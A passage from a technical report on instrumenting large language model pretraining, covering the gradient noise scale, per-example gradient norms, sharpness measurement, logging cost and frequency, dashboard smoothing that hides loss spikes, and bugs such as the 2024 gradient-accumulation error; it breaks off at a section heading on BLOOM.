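Norms that are far apart don't guarantee a good estimate either. If S were 128,000, the expected squared norms at batch sizes 32 and 1,024 would be 4,001 and 126. Multiplied by their batch sizes, these give 128,032 and 129,024. The estimate of |G|² depends on the difference between those two products, so reading the larger batch's squared norm 1% too low would make it negative. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) got some negative estimates with batches of 1 and 64 documents in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They averaged S and |G|² separately over 4,096 batches, then divided one by the other. A log should also keep the two as separate curves, because a few steps with |G|² estimates near zero can dominate an average of single-step ratios.

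### Does the noise scale predict the best batch size?

Aach and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size in 433 training runs, using models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which reaching a given loss takes 20% more data than with the smallest batch. The noise scale followed the general trend in critical batch size, but it was too low for language models and image generators and too high for image classifiers. This was also true when they changed the threshold to 10% or 30% more data. At 50%, the error for classifiers mostly disappeared, but the noise scale was still too low for the other models.

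The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When Aach and colleagues raised the learning rate of one language model by factors of 8 and 16 at a fixed batch size, the noise scale varied almost tenfold. Runs with well-tuned learning rates had similar noise scales even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. Models of different sizes also had similar noise scales at the same loss. The noise scale normally rises as the loss falls, so a gradual rise is no reason for concern.

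Merrill and colleagues found a much larger error in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured the critical batch size directly by branching off from a checkpoint, training each branch on 2 billion tokens with a different batch size, and finding the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it didn't follow the same trend.

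Part of this gap may come from the definition. Merrill and colleagues accepted any batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes, a tolerance they call arbitrary. The tolerance is lenient, because in their own full-length comparison, batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents ended with losses only 0.002 apart. Aach and colleagues argue that this method measures something closer to the largest batch that still trains properly. It is unclear whether the definition can account for a gap of several orders of magnitude.

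Merrill and colleagues used their direct measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. The run needed 43% fewer steps than one with a fixed small batch and reached a slightly lower loss. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the simple noise scale as a useful intuition for the batch size above which increases stop being worthwhile, but not an exact estimator. For language models, it looks more like a lower bound on that batch size, so a logged noise scale of a million tokens wouldn't prove that *K2-Horizon*'s 33.5-million-token batch was wasteful.

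### Gradients of single examples

The noise scale measures the total spread of the gradients. It can't show whether all examples differ a little or whether one corrupted document has a gradient a hundred times longer than the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires the gradient norm of each example, but an ordinary training step loses this information in two places. In the backward pass, one matrix multiplication per weight matrix sums the contributions of all the tokens in a microbatch. The reduction then averages the gradients across ranks. Gradients of 1 and 1 have the same average as gradients of 101 and −99, so the spread can't be recovered from the average. Storing every example's gradient is impractical. For a model with 375 billion parameters, one gradient takes 750 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and 4,096 of them take about 3 petabytes.

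But a norm is a single number, and the software can often compute it without storing the gradient. In a linear layer, a token's contribution to the weight gradient is the outer product of the layer's input x and the gradient d at its output. The norm of this matrix is ‖x‖·‖d‖. If ‖x‖ is 5 and ‖d‖ is 2, the norm is 10, regardless of the size of the matrix.

The contributions of a sequence's tokens to its gradient can reinforce each other or cancel, so the gradient's squared norm is a sum over all pairs of tokens, Σₜₛ (xₜ·xₛ)(dₜ·dₛ). Computing this sum works well for short sequences. With 8,192 tokens there are 67 million pairs, and for a matrix with 6,144 rows and columns it takes less arithmetic to build the sequence's gradient, record its norm and discard it. A run whose microbatches contain a single sequence already computes this gradient but usually adds it straight to the running total,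 so recording the norm requires a separate buffer for one layer's gradient at a time.

Another option is to measure only some layers. Aach and colleagues cite Gray and colleagues (2024), who compute per-example gradient norms with custom GPU routines. According to the title of their paper, the normalization layers are enough to predict a transformer's noise scale. These layers have about one parameter per activation entry, so each example's gradient has a few thousand numbers per layer instead of millions.

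The optimizer in *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) needs the variance of every parameter's gradient across the examples in the batch at each step. In pretraining runs of a 162-million-parameter model, a direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, and an optimized one took 1.046 times as long. The variance can also be estimated from a small part of the batch. Adding these variances over all parameters gives S, so the same calculation can produce the noise scale. A model of this size fits on one chip, though, and the overhead may be different in a run that splits its model across many chips.

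A much simpler approach is to log each rank's gradient norm before the reduction. Suppose 1,024 ranks process four sequences each. A gradient 100 times the usual length still stands out after averaging with three others, so an unusually large norm on one rank narrows the search to four sequences. The engineer can then run those four one at a time from a nearby checkpoint to find the cause.

### Sharpness and the limit on the learning rate

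A less noisy gradient still doesn't allow arbitrarily large steps, because the loss surface is curved. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, measures the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most.

A model with a single parameter θ and the loss ½λθ² shows why sharpness matters. The curvature is λ and the gradient is λθ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ. Every step multiplies θ by the same factor. Starting from θ = 1:

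| ηλ | Factor per step | θ after one, two and three steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Converges |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Overshoots but converges |
| 2 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Bounces forever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 | Diverges |

Once ηλ exceeds 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into independent directions that each behave this way, so the learning rate η must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the curvature in the sharpest direction.

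A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, so crossing the limit doesn't necessarily ruin a run. With a constant learning rate, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then oscillate around it, according to earlier work summarized in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). The loss becomes bumpier but continues to fall over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and it means that a sharpness near the threshold is normal.

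Whether the next step raises the loss depends on the direction of the update. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with gradient descent and saw the loss keep falling after the sharpness had passed 2/η. The loss rose only when the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/|g|², also passed 2/η. They propose using this second crossing to predict loss spikes.

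### Power iteration and its cost

For a model with 375 billion parameters, H has about 10²³ entries, so no computer can store it. Power iteration finds the sharpness using only products of H with a vector. It starts from a random vector v, computes Hv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats with the result as the new v. Each multiplication stretches v most in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and vᵀHv approaches that eigenvalue. For example, if H has eigenvalues 10 and 5 and v starts with equal parts of both directions, the successive estimates are 7.5, 9, 9.7 and 9.9. If the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is negative, the method finds it instead of the largest positive one, so the log needs to keep the sign.

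*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives the standard way to calculate Hv. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the parameters. An ordinary gradient takes about three matrix multiplications per weight matrix, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Differentiating through those three adds about six more. Each iteration takes about as much compute as three ordinary gradients, or two if the software keeps the first gradient's calculation in memory.

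*Flatland* (2026), which studies gradient descent with large steps, allows up to 100 iterations per sharpness measurement. On a full training batch, 100 iterations would take about as much compute as 200 to 300 training steps. On 64 of the 4,096 sequences in a *K2-Horizon* batch, they would take about as much as three to five steps. But small batches tend to give higher readings, because the sharpest directions of individual examples partly average out in a larger batch, so sharpness curves are comparable only if the batch size stays the same.

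Software can be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. Kalra and colleagues note that fast attention routines such as FlashAttention usually don't support second derivatives, and that the iteration can need hundreds of rounds or fail to converge. An engineer can avoid second derivatives by approximating Hv from the difference between the gradients at two nearby parameter values, but in low precision the rounding errors may be larger than that difference. Bai and colleagues used Hessian-vector products on a model with 187 million parameters and describe the method as computationally demanding for models with far more than 200 million.

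### How Adam and Muon change the limit

Adam divides each step by √v, the square root of its second moment, so the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of the √v values. Without weight decay, momentum raises the limit on this sharpness from 2/η to (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9. According to Kalra and colleagues, weight decay lowers the 2/η in this formula by the decay strength. This hardly matters in practice, because 2/η is about 13,333 at a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, while a typical decay strength is 0.05.

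Bai and colleagues tested the limit on a one-parameter quadratic with a curvature of 1. At each learning rate, Adam's loss fell at first and then rose sharply when η/√v reached about 38. The curvature stayed constant, but the gradients shrank during training, so √v fell and Adam's effective steps grew. Halving √v for every parameter doubles the preconditioned sharpness even though H is the same, so the sharpness of H alone is a poor guide to the stability of an Adam run.

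Anyone comparing logs also needs to check which definition the code uses. Kalra and colleagues include the factor of 19 in the threshold, while Bai and colleagues divide the curvature by 19 and keep the threshold at 2/η. Both definitions are valid, but their logged values differ by a factor of 19 for the same model.

The evidence for Muon is less settled. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters and found that a form of sharpness adapted to its updates still levelled off near 2/η. They also calculated an effective curvature from how the loss changes along an update. This curvature has a different limit, which falls when batch noise makes the update less aligned with the true gradient. In runs with 130 million parameters, the effective curvature approached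 its limit before the adapted sharpness approached 2/η. Muon runs therefore need their own thresholds, and these results may not fully carry over to the usual version, which uses momentum.

### Cheaper substitutes for sharpness

Kalra and colleagues propose a measure called critical sharpness, which needs no second derivatives. They take the update direction that the optimizer has already computed and search for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c. In the one-parameter example with λ = 10, the loss rises once η exceeds 0.2, so the critical sharpness is 10, which equals the true sharpness.

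The search starts from the previous η_c and doubles or halves it until the loss crosses its current value. Four rounds of bisection then narrow the range, leaving an error of at most about 3% in η_c. The whole procedure usually takes five or six forward passes, which is about as much compute as two ordinary gradients on the same batch and roughly 100 times less than 100 rounds of power iteration.

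The larger error arises because critical sharpness measures curvature along the update rather than along the sharpest direction. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient along each eigenvector. If the curvatures are 10 and 1 and the gradient has equal components along both directions, the critical sharpness is 5.5, which is 45% below the true sharpness. It can therefore rise when the update turns towards a sharper direction, even if the loss surface hasn't become sharper.

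Kalra and colleagues saw such a difference in small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. The true sharpness rose gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the threshold. The two agreed better in an AdamW-trained language model with about 100 million parameters. There, critical sharpness followed the rises and falls of the preconditioned sharpness but oscillated below the stability threshold. Kalra and colleagues plot the curves for comparison but don't give a percentage error.

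They also applied the method to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the stage after it, as expected with a falling learning rate. They used batches about 1/60 the size of those in the original run and rebuilt Adam's averages over 100 steps because they didn't have the saved optimizer state. They measured only critical sharpness on this model, so its error relative to the full measurement is unknown at this size.

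*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses another substitute, which estimates sharpness by perturbing the parameters. On checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million parameters, the estimate closely followed the true sharpness throughout pretraining. According to the paper, calculating the true sharpness is infeasible for models with billions of parameters, so the evidence for the estimate's accuracy comes from a model at least 70 times smaller.

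Some evidence suggests that critical sharpness is useful at 7 billion parameters, even though its error is unknown. Kalra and colleagues computed updates of OLMo-2 7B from different mixes of maths and general web text, and measured how large a step they could take along each update before the loss on various tasks rose. The mix that allowed the largest step contained about 70% web text. When they trained on such mixes, about 60% web text gave the best balance between learning maths and keeping general knowledge. An engineer can similarly use critical sharpness to compare data mixes or learning rates from the same checkpoint, since these comparisons don't require it to equal the true sharpness.

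## Deciding how often to log and what it costs

Most quantities in the minimal set take little work to compute once, but the largest run in *K2-Horizon* had 450,000 steps. Over that many steps, logging that slows each one by 1% uses as much compute as 4,500 steps, slightly more than the run lost in its deepest rollback (4,217 steps). The overhead has four parts: extra arithmetic, extra communication between ranks, waiting for values to leave the accelerator, and storage. Estimating them separately helps because each has a different remedy.

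### Arithmetic, communication and waiting

Simple statistics need very little arithmetic. The root mean square of the activations takes about two operations per number, or 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per batch for one vector per token in each of the K2 model's 61 layers. Training on that batch takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token, so the statistic adds about 0.0005% to the arithmetic. The slowdown is larger than that because the chip has to read the activations from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

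Statistics that need matrix multiplications take much more compute. In *Activation-Keyed Momentum*, Hong and Qu (2026) propose an optimizer that multiplies momentum matrices by matrices of activation statistics at every step. They calculate that this adds 10.0% to the arithmetic of a step in a model with 67 million parameters and 18.1% in one with 1 billion. A logged statistic that needs a similar product for every weight matrix would have a similar overhead. Measuring sharpness by power iteration can take as much compute as hundreds of training steps, so it isn't suitable for routine logging.

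Communication time depends more on the number of reductions than on the amount of data. Combining one 4-byte value across ranks takes almost as long as combining a few thousand bytes, because most of that time is spent starting the operation and waiting for the slowest rank. The monitor in OLMo-core performs two reductions for each sharded parameter tensor, one for the mean and one for the variance, and two more for its gradient. With 600 tensors, it performs 2,400 small reductions per step. Code could instead collect the sums and sums of squares of all tensors into one list and combine them in a single reduction, although the variance would be less precise for tensors whose mean is large compared with their spread.

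The waiting that logging causes is easier to overlook. The server's ordinary processor, the CPU, queues operations for the accelerator, the GPU, which does the heavy calculations. Normally the CPU stays well ahead, so the GPU always has something to do. When logging code reads a value from the GPU, for example with PyTorch's `.item()`, the CPU stops until the GPU has finished the work that produces it. As Ruiz (2026) explains in *PyTorch and CPU-GPU Synchronizations*, the CPU can't schedule new work during this time. The GPU may then run out of work and sit idle while the CPU refills the queue.

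If each fetch leaves the GPU idle for 50 microseconds, fetching 20 statistics for each of 61 layers one at a time wastes 61 milliseconds per step. That is 1.2% of a five-second step but 61% of a 0.1-second step. Collecting all 1,220 values in one array on the GPU and copying it once removes nearly all of this delay. The code can also start the copy and read the result a step later, so the CPU never has to stop. But a crash may destroy the values that haven't been copied yet, which are often the ones an engineer needs most.

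Some of these waits come from code that doesn't look like logging. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* gives the example of an `if` statement that tests a value on the GPU, such as whether the loss is too high. According to *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* (ezyang, 2026), selecting entries with a true-or-false mask also forces a wait, and creating a small constant directly on the GPU can too. An engineer who has removed every `.item()` may therefore still find gaps in the GPU's timeline.

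### How logging code can change the run

Compilers speed up training by combining many small operations into a few larger ones, and logging code can interfere with this. OLMo-core's monitor takes its readings with small functions called hooks, which it excludes from compilation. The compiler normally has to break its work at each hook, so it can't combine the operations before the hook with those after it. Logging less often doesn't remove these breaks, because the monitor checks its interval setting inside the hook. With an interval of 100, the hooks still run at every step but do nothing on 99 of every 100. Avoiding the breaks would require removing the hooks between readings or switching between two compiled versions of the model.

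The breaks can also change the numbers slightly. A combined operation may keep an intermediate result in higher precision, while separate operations round it to 16 bits. A run with hooks may therefore not match the same run without them bit for bit, which matters when an engineer turns on extra logging to reproduce a fault.

The same monitor also needs extra memory, because to find the largest absolute activation it first makes a temporary copy of the tensor with all signs removed. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens with 6,144 values each, this copy takes about 100 megabytes at 16 bits. For the output scores over K2-Horizon's vocabulary, it would take 4.1 gigabytes unless the scores are split across chips. A run that already fills its memory could crash or need smaller microbatches.

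Logging software can change what the model learns. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) compared two tools that record gradients and noticed that the older one, LogIX, froze parameters outside the layers it was tracking without warning. The model therefore had less training work to do with logging than without it. This would have made LogIX look faster than it was, so Nautiyal unfroze the parameters before measuring.

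### A storage budget for a 375-billion-parameter run

The storage needed for different records of the K2 run varies by a factor of more than 100 million. The table counts only the numbers, at 4 bytes each, except for activations, which take 2. Names, timestamps and file formats can make the smaller entries several times larger.

| Record | One step | All 450,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 statistics for each of 61 layers | 4.9 kB | 2.2 GB |
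| Loss of each of the 4,096 sequences | 16 kB | 7.4 GB |
| Load of each of 192 experts in 58 layers | 45 kB | 20 GB |
| Loss of every token | 134 MB | 60 TB |
| Activations of one layer, one vector per token | 412 GB | 186,000 TB |
| One copy of all gradients | 1.5 TB | 683,000 TB |

The first three records together would fit on a memory stick, so storage is no reason to log them less often than every step. The loss of each sequence is especially worth logging, because the forward pass already computes it and an engineer could use it later to search the whole run for unusual documents.

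Gradients and activations are practical to save only at selected steps. The K2 run has about 90 saved checkpoints. If Adam's averages are stored in 32 bits like the parameters, each checkpoint takes about 4.6 TB, and all of them together take about 410 TB. Saving the gradients with each checkpoint would add 137 TB, or a third.

Saving only part of a gradient reduces storage but not necessarily communication. OLMo-core assembles the full gradient tensor from all ranks before saving a small corner of it. In a layer like K2-Horizon's, one of the expert weight matrices has 2.1 billion entries across all 192 experts. If the software stores these as a single tensor, assembling its gradient takes 8.5 gigabytes of memory, even if the saved corner is only a few kilobytes.

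### What two tools measured

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*, measured the logging overhead of RankLens, which records a distributed run so that an engineer can later replay one of its ranks on a single GPU. The basic recording contains the type, size and duration of each communication between ranks. It slowed training by less than 4% for models with 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 8 to 64 A100 GPUs. A full recording also contains the data that the ranks exchange, such as gradients. Its overhead was higher and grew with model size and communication volume, and the team recommends it only for diagnosing specific problems.

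The figure of 4% therefore doesn't apply to statistics of gradients or activations, because the basic recording contains neither. The percentage also depends on the hardware. The test cluster had 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per server, compared with 3,200 in the K2 cluster. Each step takes longer on a slow network, so the same logging work adds a smaller percentage to the step time.

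Nautiyal's tool, Traceprop, records a compressed version of each training example's gradient, along with statistics for estimating how much an example influenced the model. He tested it on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. Each test ran for 200 steps on one A100, with batches of eight sequences of 128 tokens. Traceprop added 2.6% to training time, while LogIX in its default configuration added 148%.

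Of LogIX's 148% overhead, 138 percentage points come from a separate pass over the data before training. LogIX can also do everything in one pass, which adds only 10.7% and gave better results in Nautiyal's quality test. Nautiyal's tool has about a quarter of that one-pass overhead.

The overhead was also higher on a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, where Traceprop added 11.3% and single-pass LogIX 27.0%. The two model sizes used different number formats, so these results don't establish a trend. Profiling the larger model showed that the CPU was the bottleneck in Traceprop's logging step, even though the tool keeps its data on the GPU until the end of the run to avoid waiting. Nautiyal couldn't fully explain the increase.

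The overhead in a frontier pretraining run could be higher or lower than in this test. A K2 step processes 32,768 times as many tokens as a step in the Pythia test, so a fixed delay for each hook would be a much smaller share of the step's time. But pretraining updates all the parameters rather than small added matrices, and their gradients are spread over many ranks, so recording a compressed gradient for each example would take much more work.

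Occasional delays also slow large runs more, because all the other ranks have to wait for a delayed one. Suppose logging delays each rank on one step in a thousand, independently of the others. With 8 ranks, 0.8% of steps have a delayed rank, but with 1,024 ranks, 64% do. Neither tool's tests went beyond 64 GPUs. The safest way to measure the overhead is to alternate short stretches with and without logging on the full cluster and compare the time per step.

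### The chance of catching a short event

If a run logs every k-th step, an event that starts at a random time and lasts d steps has a d/k chance of appearing in the log, up to 100%. A four-step event has a 40% chance if the run logs every tenth step and a 4% chance if it logs every hundredth. Half of the loss spikes in the first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s largest run lasted four steps or fewer.

Even an event that appears in the log may look milder than it was. If the loss goes from 0.9 to 1.2, 5.0, 2.0 and 1.1 before it recovers, a single reading is more likely to be one of the three lower values than the peak. Logging at fixed intervals can also miss a repeating fault entirely. If a fault occurs every 500 steps and the run logs every 100, the log will include either every occurrence or none, depending on the step at which the fault first occurs.

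Keeping the maximum since the last reading avoids most of these losses. Each rank updates its stored maximum at every step, and the ranks combine their maxima only once every hundred steps. The log then contains the peak of every event, although it gives the time only to within a hundred steps. This works for the largest activation and the largest attention logit because taking the maximum over steps and then over ranks gives the same result as the reverse order.

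Keeping a running maximum on each rank and combining the maxima later doesn't work for a gradient norm whose parts are spread across ranks. If two ranks have squared norms of 9 and 1 at one step and 1 and 9 at the next, the true total is 10 both times, but adding the two maxima gives 18. The ranks have to add their squared norms at every step, which a run with gradient clipping already does.

### How smoothing and dashboards hide the event

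A log that records every step can still produce a misleading chart. Suppose the loss is 0.90, rises to 1.10 for four steps, and then returns to 0.90. The K2 loss normally fluctuates by about 0.012 from step to step, so the rise is very clear in the raw data. The table shows what remains of the rise after several kinds of smoothing. The K2 team publishes its training logs through Weights & Biases (W&B), whose *Smooth line plots* lists every method in the table except the running median as an option.

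| Smoothing | Highest value on the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Exponential average, weight 0.9 | 0.969 |
| Exponential average, weight 0.99 | 0.908 |
| Running average over 101 steps | 0.908 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation of 50 steps | 0.906 |
| Running median over 201 steps | 0.900 |

The exponential average with a weight of 0.99 moves 1% of the way towards each new value, so four steps take it 3.9% of the way from 0.90 to 1.10. The resulting bump is smaller than the ordinary fluctuation in the raw loss. A running median over 201 values hardly changes, because only four of them are unusual. *K2-Horizon* uses such a median in one chart but also shows the loss at every step in grey behind it.

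W&B's default smoothing method adjusts to the width of the chart, so the same setting averages over more steps when the chart covers a longer run. An event that is visible in a chart of 1,000 steps may disappear in a chart of 450,000. The original data stays in the background as a faint line unless the user turns it off.

Dashboards also limit the number of points they draw. According to W&B's *Point aggregation*, the default mode, called "full fidelity", divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. It also calculates each bucket's minimum and maximum, but shows them only as shading that is off by default. If a chart of 450,000 steps has 1,000 buckets, each covers 450 steps, and the line has a 0.9% chance of showing a four-step event. Users can see the event by zooming in far enough, but only if they know where to look.

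The alternative mode draws 1,500 points at random, which gives the event a 1.3% chance of appearing. According to a separate W&B support page, the limit is 1,000 points and the selection changes on reload. The two pages may describe different versions. Some charts of grouped runs instead average the values within at most 250 buckets. In a chart of 450,000 steps, that would reduce a four-step rise of 0.20 to 0.0004.

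Other tools have similar limits. Comet allows 15,000 values per metric and thins out longer series, according to its *Rate limits and performance*. For 450,000 steps, this leaves about one value in 30. TensorBoard, a common open-source viewer, thins its data at random by default, according to the help text quoted in the web answer *tensorboard doesnt show all data points*. The option `--samples_per_plugin scalars=0` keeps every value of ordinary curves.

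It is therefore safer to write every value to ordinary files and treat the dashboard as a preview. W&B recommends fewer than 10,000 points per metric, which for this run means about one reading every 45 steps. W&B's *Logging at scale and performance* adds that too many different metrics cause more slowdowns than too many steps. A good compromise is to send the dashboard a few dozen curves, each with its minimum and maximum per interval, and keep the thousands of layer statistics in files. W&B users can download the full history through its API, and should do so before relying on a chart to investigate a spike.

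### A schedule with four levels

The schedule below gives each quantity the lowest logging frequency that still catches the events it is meant to reveal. The storage figures are for a run the size of K2-Horizon's largest.

| When | What to record | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Loss overall, by source and by sequence; learning rate; gradient norm, global and per layer; skipped updates; which data was in the batch | About 10 GB for the run |
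| Every 100 steps | Parameter norms; typical activation sizes; largest activations and attention logits since the last reading; expert loads | Less than 1 GB for the run |
| At retained checkpoints | Held-out loss; attention entropy and detailed activation statistics on fixed text; critical sharpness; gradient norms of single examples | Small beside the checkpoint itself |
| After an alarm | Raw gradients; activations for suspicious sequences; data exchanged between ranks | 1.5 TB per step for gradients alone |

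Parameter norms change slowly, so they can be logged less often than the gradient norm, which can rise and fall within a few steps. An engineer testing a new optimizer or number format might take the second group of readings every ten steps for the first few thousand steps, when setup mistakes are most likely to show up.

Measurements on checkpoints don't have to slow training, since other machines can load the saved parameters. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) collected activation statistics from finished models this way, with only forward passes over 5,000 text samples. In four of the models, random subsets of 1,000 or 2,000 samples gave maxima of the same order of magnitude. Agreement this rough is enough to spot a layer whose activations have grown a hundredfold, but not one whose activations have grown by 20%. Measurements on checkpoints also miss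 any problem that begins and ends between two of them.

A full recording triggered by an alarm usually starts too late to capture the original event. The K2 team's monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes, and by then the gradients of a four-step spike were gone. Engineers can return to the last checkpoint before the spike, at most 250 steps earlier, and replay the same batches with full logging. Saving the gradients of ten steps around the spike would take about 15 TB.

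A replay doesn't always reproduce the problem. In *K2-Horizon*, the loss spike near step 199,540 of the first phase recurred in five of the six replays that reached that point, but some hardware faults may never recur. To record these faults, a run could keep recent data in the servers' ordinary memory and write it to disk only after an alarm. The losses of all tokens over the last 250 steps would take 34 gigabytes in total, and each K2 server has about 1,600 gigabytes of memory. A run might also be able to keep recent gradients. With 1,024 chips on 128 servers, each server's share of the gradient would be about 12 gigabytes, so the last 20 steps would take 240 gigabytes per server. The alarm would have to fire within 20 steps of the fault, and engineers would first need to test how much the constant copying slows the run.

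## Checking that a logged number is computed correctly

Recording a value at every step doesn't help if the code computes it wrongly. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 errors that spoiled a training run without producing an error message. They traced 32% to the users' own code, 32% to the training framework and 12% to hardware. Most of the cases come from public bug reports, so the shares may differ in large private runs.

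### Errors in averages, norms and sums

Suppose a rank processes two microbatches, one with 100 tokens and a mean loss of 4.0, the other with 900 tokens and a mean loss of 2.0. The loss per token is (100 × 4.0 + 900 × 2.0)/1,000 = 2.2, but code that averages the two losses equally logs 3.0. The two averages agree when all microbatches have the same number of tokens, as in a pretraining run that fills every sequence to its full length. The same code can work for months and then give wrong values when somebody uses it to fine-tune a model on conversations of varying length.

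To combine gradient norms across ranks, the code must add their squares and take the square root. If one rank holds a slice of the gradient with norm 3 and another holds a slice with norm 4, the joint norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7. The code must also count parameters that exist in several copies only once. If both ranks also hold a copy of the same small layer, whose gradient has norm 12, the correct total is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, but code that counts both copies gets 17.7. If gradient clipping uses the same code, it also shrinks the gradients too much.

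With a clipping limit of 1.0, code that logs the gradient norm after clipping records norms of 0.4, 1.3 and 25 as 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0. If the logged norm often equals the clipping limit but never exceeds it, that is a good reason to check whether the code logs the norm before or after clipping.

A value from a single rank is noisy as well as incomplete. If 1,024 ranks each process four sequences, the loss on one rank fluctuates about √1,024 = 32 times as much as the loss of the whole batch. The K2 run's usual fluctuation of 0.012 would become about 0.4 on one rank, enough to hide a rise of 0.2. A maximum is even less reliable, because an extreme activation in one sequence has only a 0.1% chance of being on the logged rank.

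Sums in low precision can stop growing. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so code that adds 4,096 values of 1.0 one at a time gets stuck at 256 and logs a mean of 0.06 instead of 1. In FP32, the same sum would get stuck at 16.8 million, which is less than the number of tokens in a K2 batch. Most software avoids this by adding numbers in blocks, but an FP32 token counter that goes up by one would still stop there. In FP16, the square of 0.0001 rounds to zero, so squaring small gradients before converting them to a higher precision can produce a norm of zero.

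### Step numbers after a restart

A run that crashes at step 10,180 and resumes from a checkpoint at step 10,000 logs steps 10,001 to 10,180 twice. If the loss at step 10,150 was 5.0 the first time and 0.9 the second, a tool that averages duplicates shows 2.95, and one that keeps only the latest value shows 0.9, which erases the spike. Giving every row a restart number as well as a step number, and deleting nothing, is safer. A reader can then pick out the steps that led to the final model and still look up the discarded ones.

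A wrong step number can also damage training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a case at ByteDance in which a resumed run overwrote the optimizer's step variable, and engineers needed three days to find the cause by hand. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, *m*, and of the squared gradient, *v*. Both start at zero, so Adam uses the step count *t* to correct them early in training, dividing *m* by 1 − β₁ᵗ and *v* by 1 − β₂ᵗ. If *t* goes back to 1 while the averages keep their values, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the corrected *m* is 10 times too large and the corrected √*v* is about 4.5 times too large. The next update is proportional to *m*/√*v*, so it is about 2.2 times too large.

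### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

In October 2024, engineers realized that several widely used libraries were giving microbatches equal weight when they trained models, not just when they logged the loss. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), an article by the makers of a fine-tuning library, dates the first discovery of the error to 2021 and credits Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it. Splitting a batch into microbatches should give the same result as processing it whole. But when Unsloth split batches of 16 sequences, the training loss was always higher with more microbatches.

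The gap came from the denominator of the loss. When Unsloth took the division by the number of tokens out of the loss, the curves for all microbatch sizes coincided. Adding up the gradients in FP32 had not removed the gap, although rounding error in that sum was a popular explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the default loss function for models in its Transformers library averaged over the tokens of one microbatch, and the library's training program relied on it. The corrected code adds up the losses of all tokens and divides by the number of non-padding tokens in the whole step.

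The error changed how much each token influenced the model. In the example with 100 and 900 tokens, every token should have a weight of 1/1,000. Averaging the two microbatches equally gives each token in the short one a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/1,800, so tokens in the short microbatch count nine times as much.

Unsloth measured the effect by training the same LoRA adapter with different microbatch sizes. The final weights were 0.0196 to 0.0286 away from those of the unsplit run, and the distance grew with the number of microbatches. Rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. Unsloth says its fix reduces the distance by more than a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with a rounding error of 0.0068. The article doesn't include a test of whether the error made the finished models worse.

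Unsloth's claim that the error affected everyone's pretraining is too broad, because averaging microbatches equally gives the correct loss when they have the same number of tokens. Its proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, whatever its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be too low and make a run look better than it is. For example, if a 900-token microbatch has a loss of 4.0 per token and a 100-token one has a loss of 2.0, averaging them equally gives 3.0 instead of the correct 3.8.

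Hugging Face had a first fix within a day, but related mistakes still occur. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, a 2026 change to the popular training library DeepSpeed, deals with losses that combine two forward passes, one through DeepSpeed's wrapper and one directly through the model inside it. DeepSpeed divided only the gradient from the wrapper's pass by the number of microbatches, so with eight microbatches, the gradient from the other pass was eight times too large.

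### How copies of BLOOM's weights drifted apart

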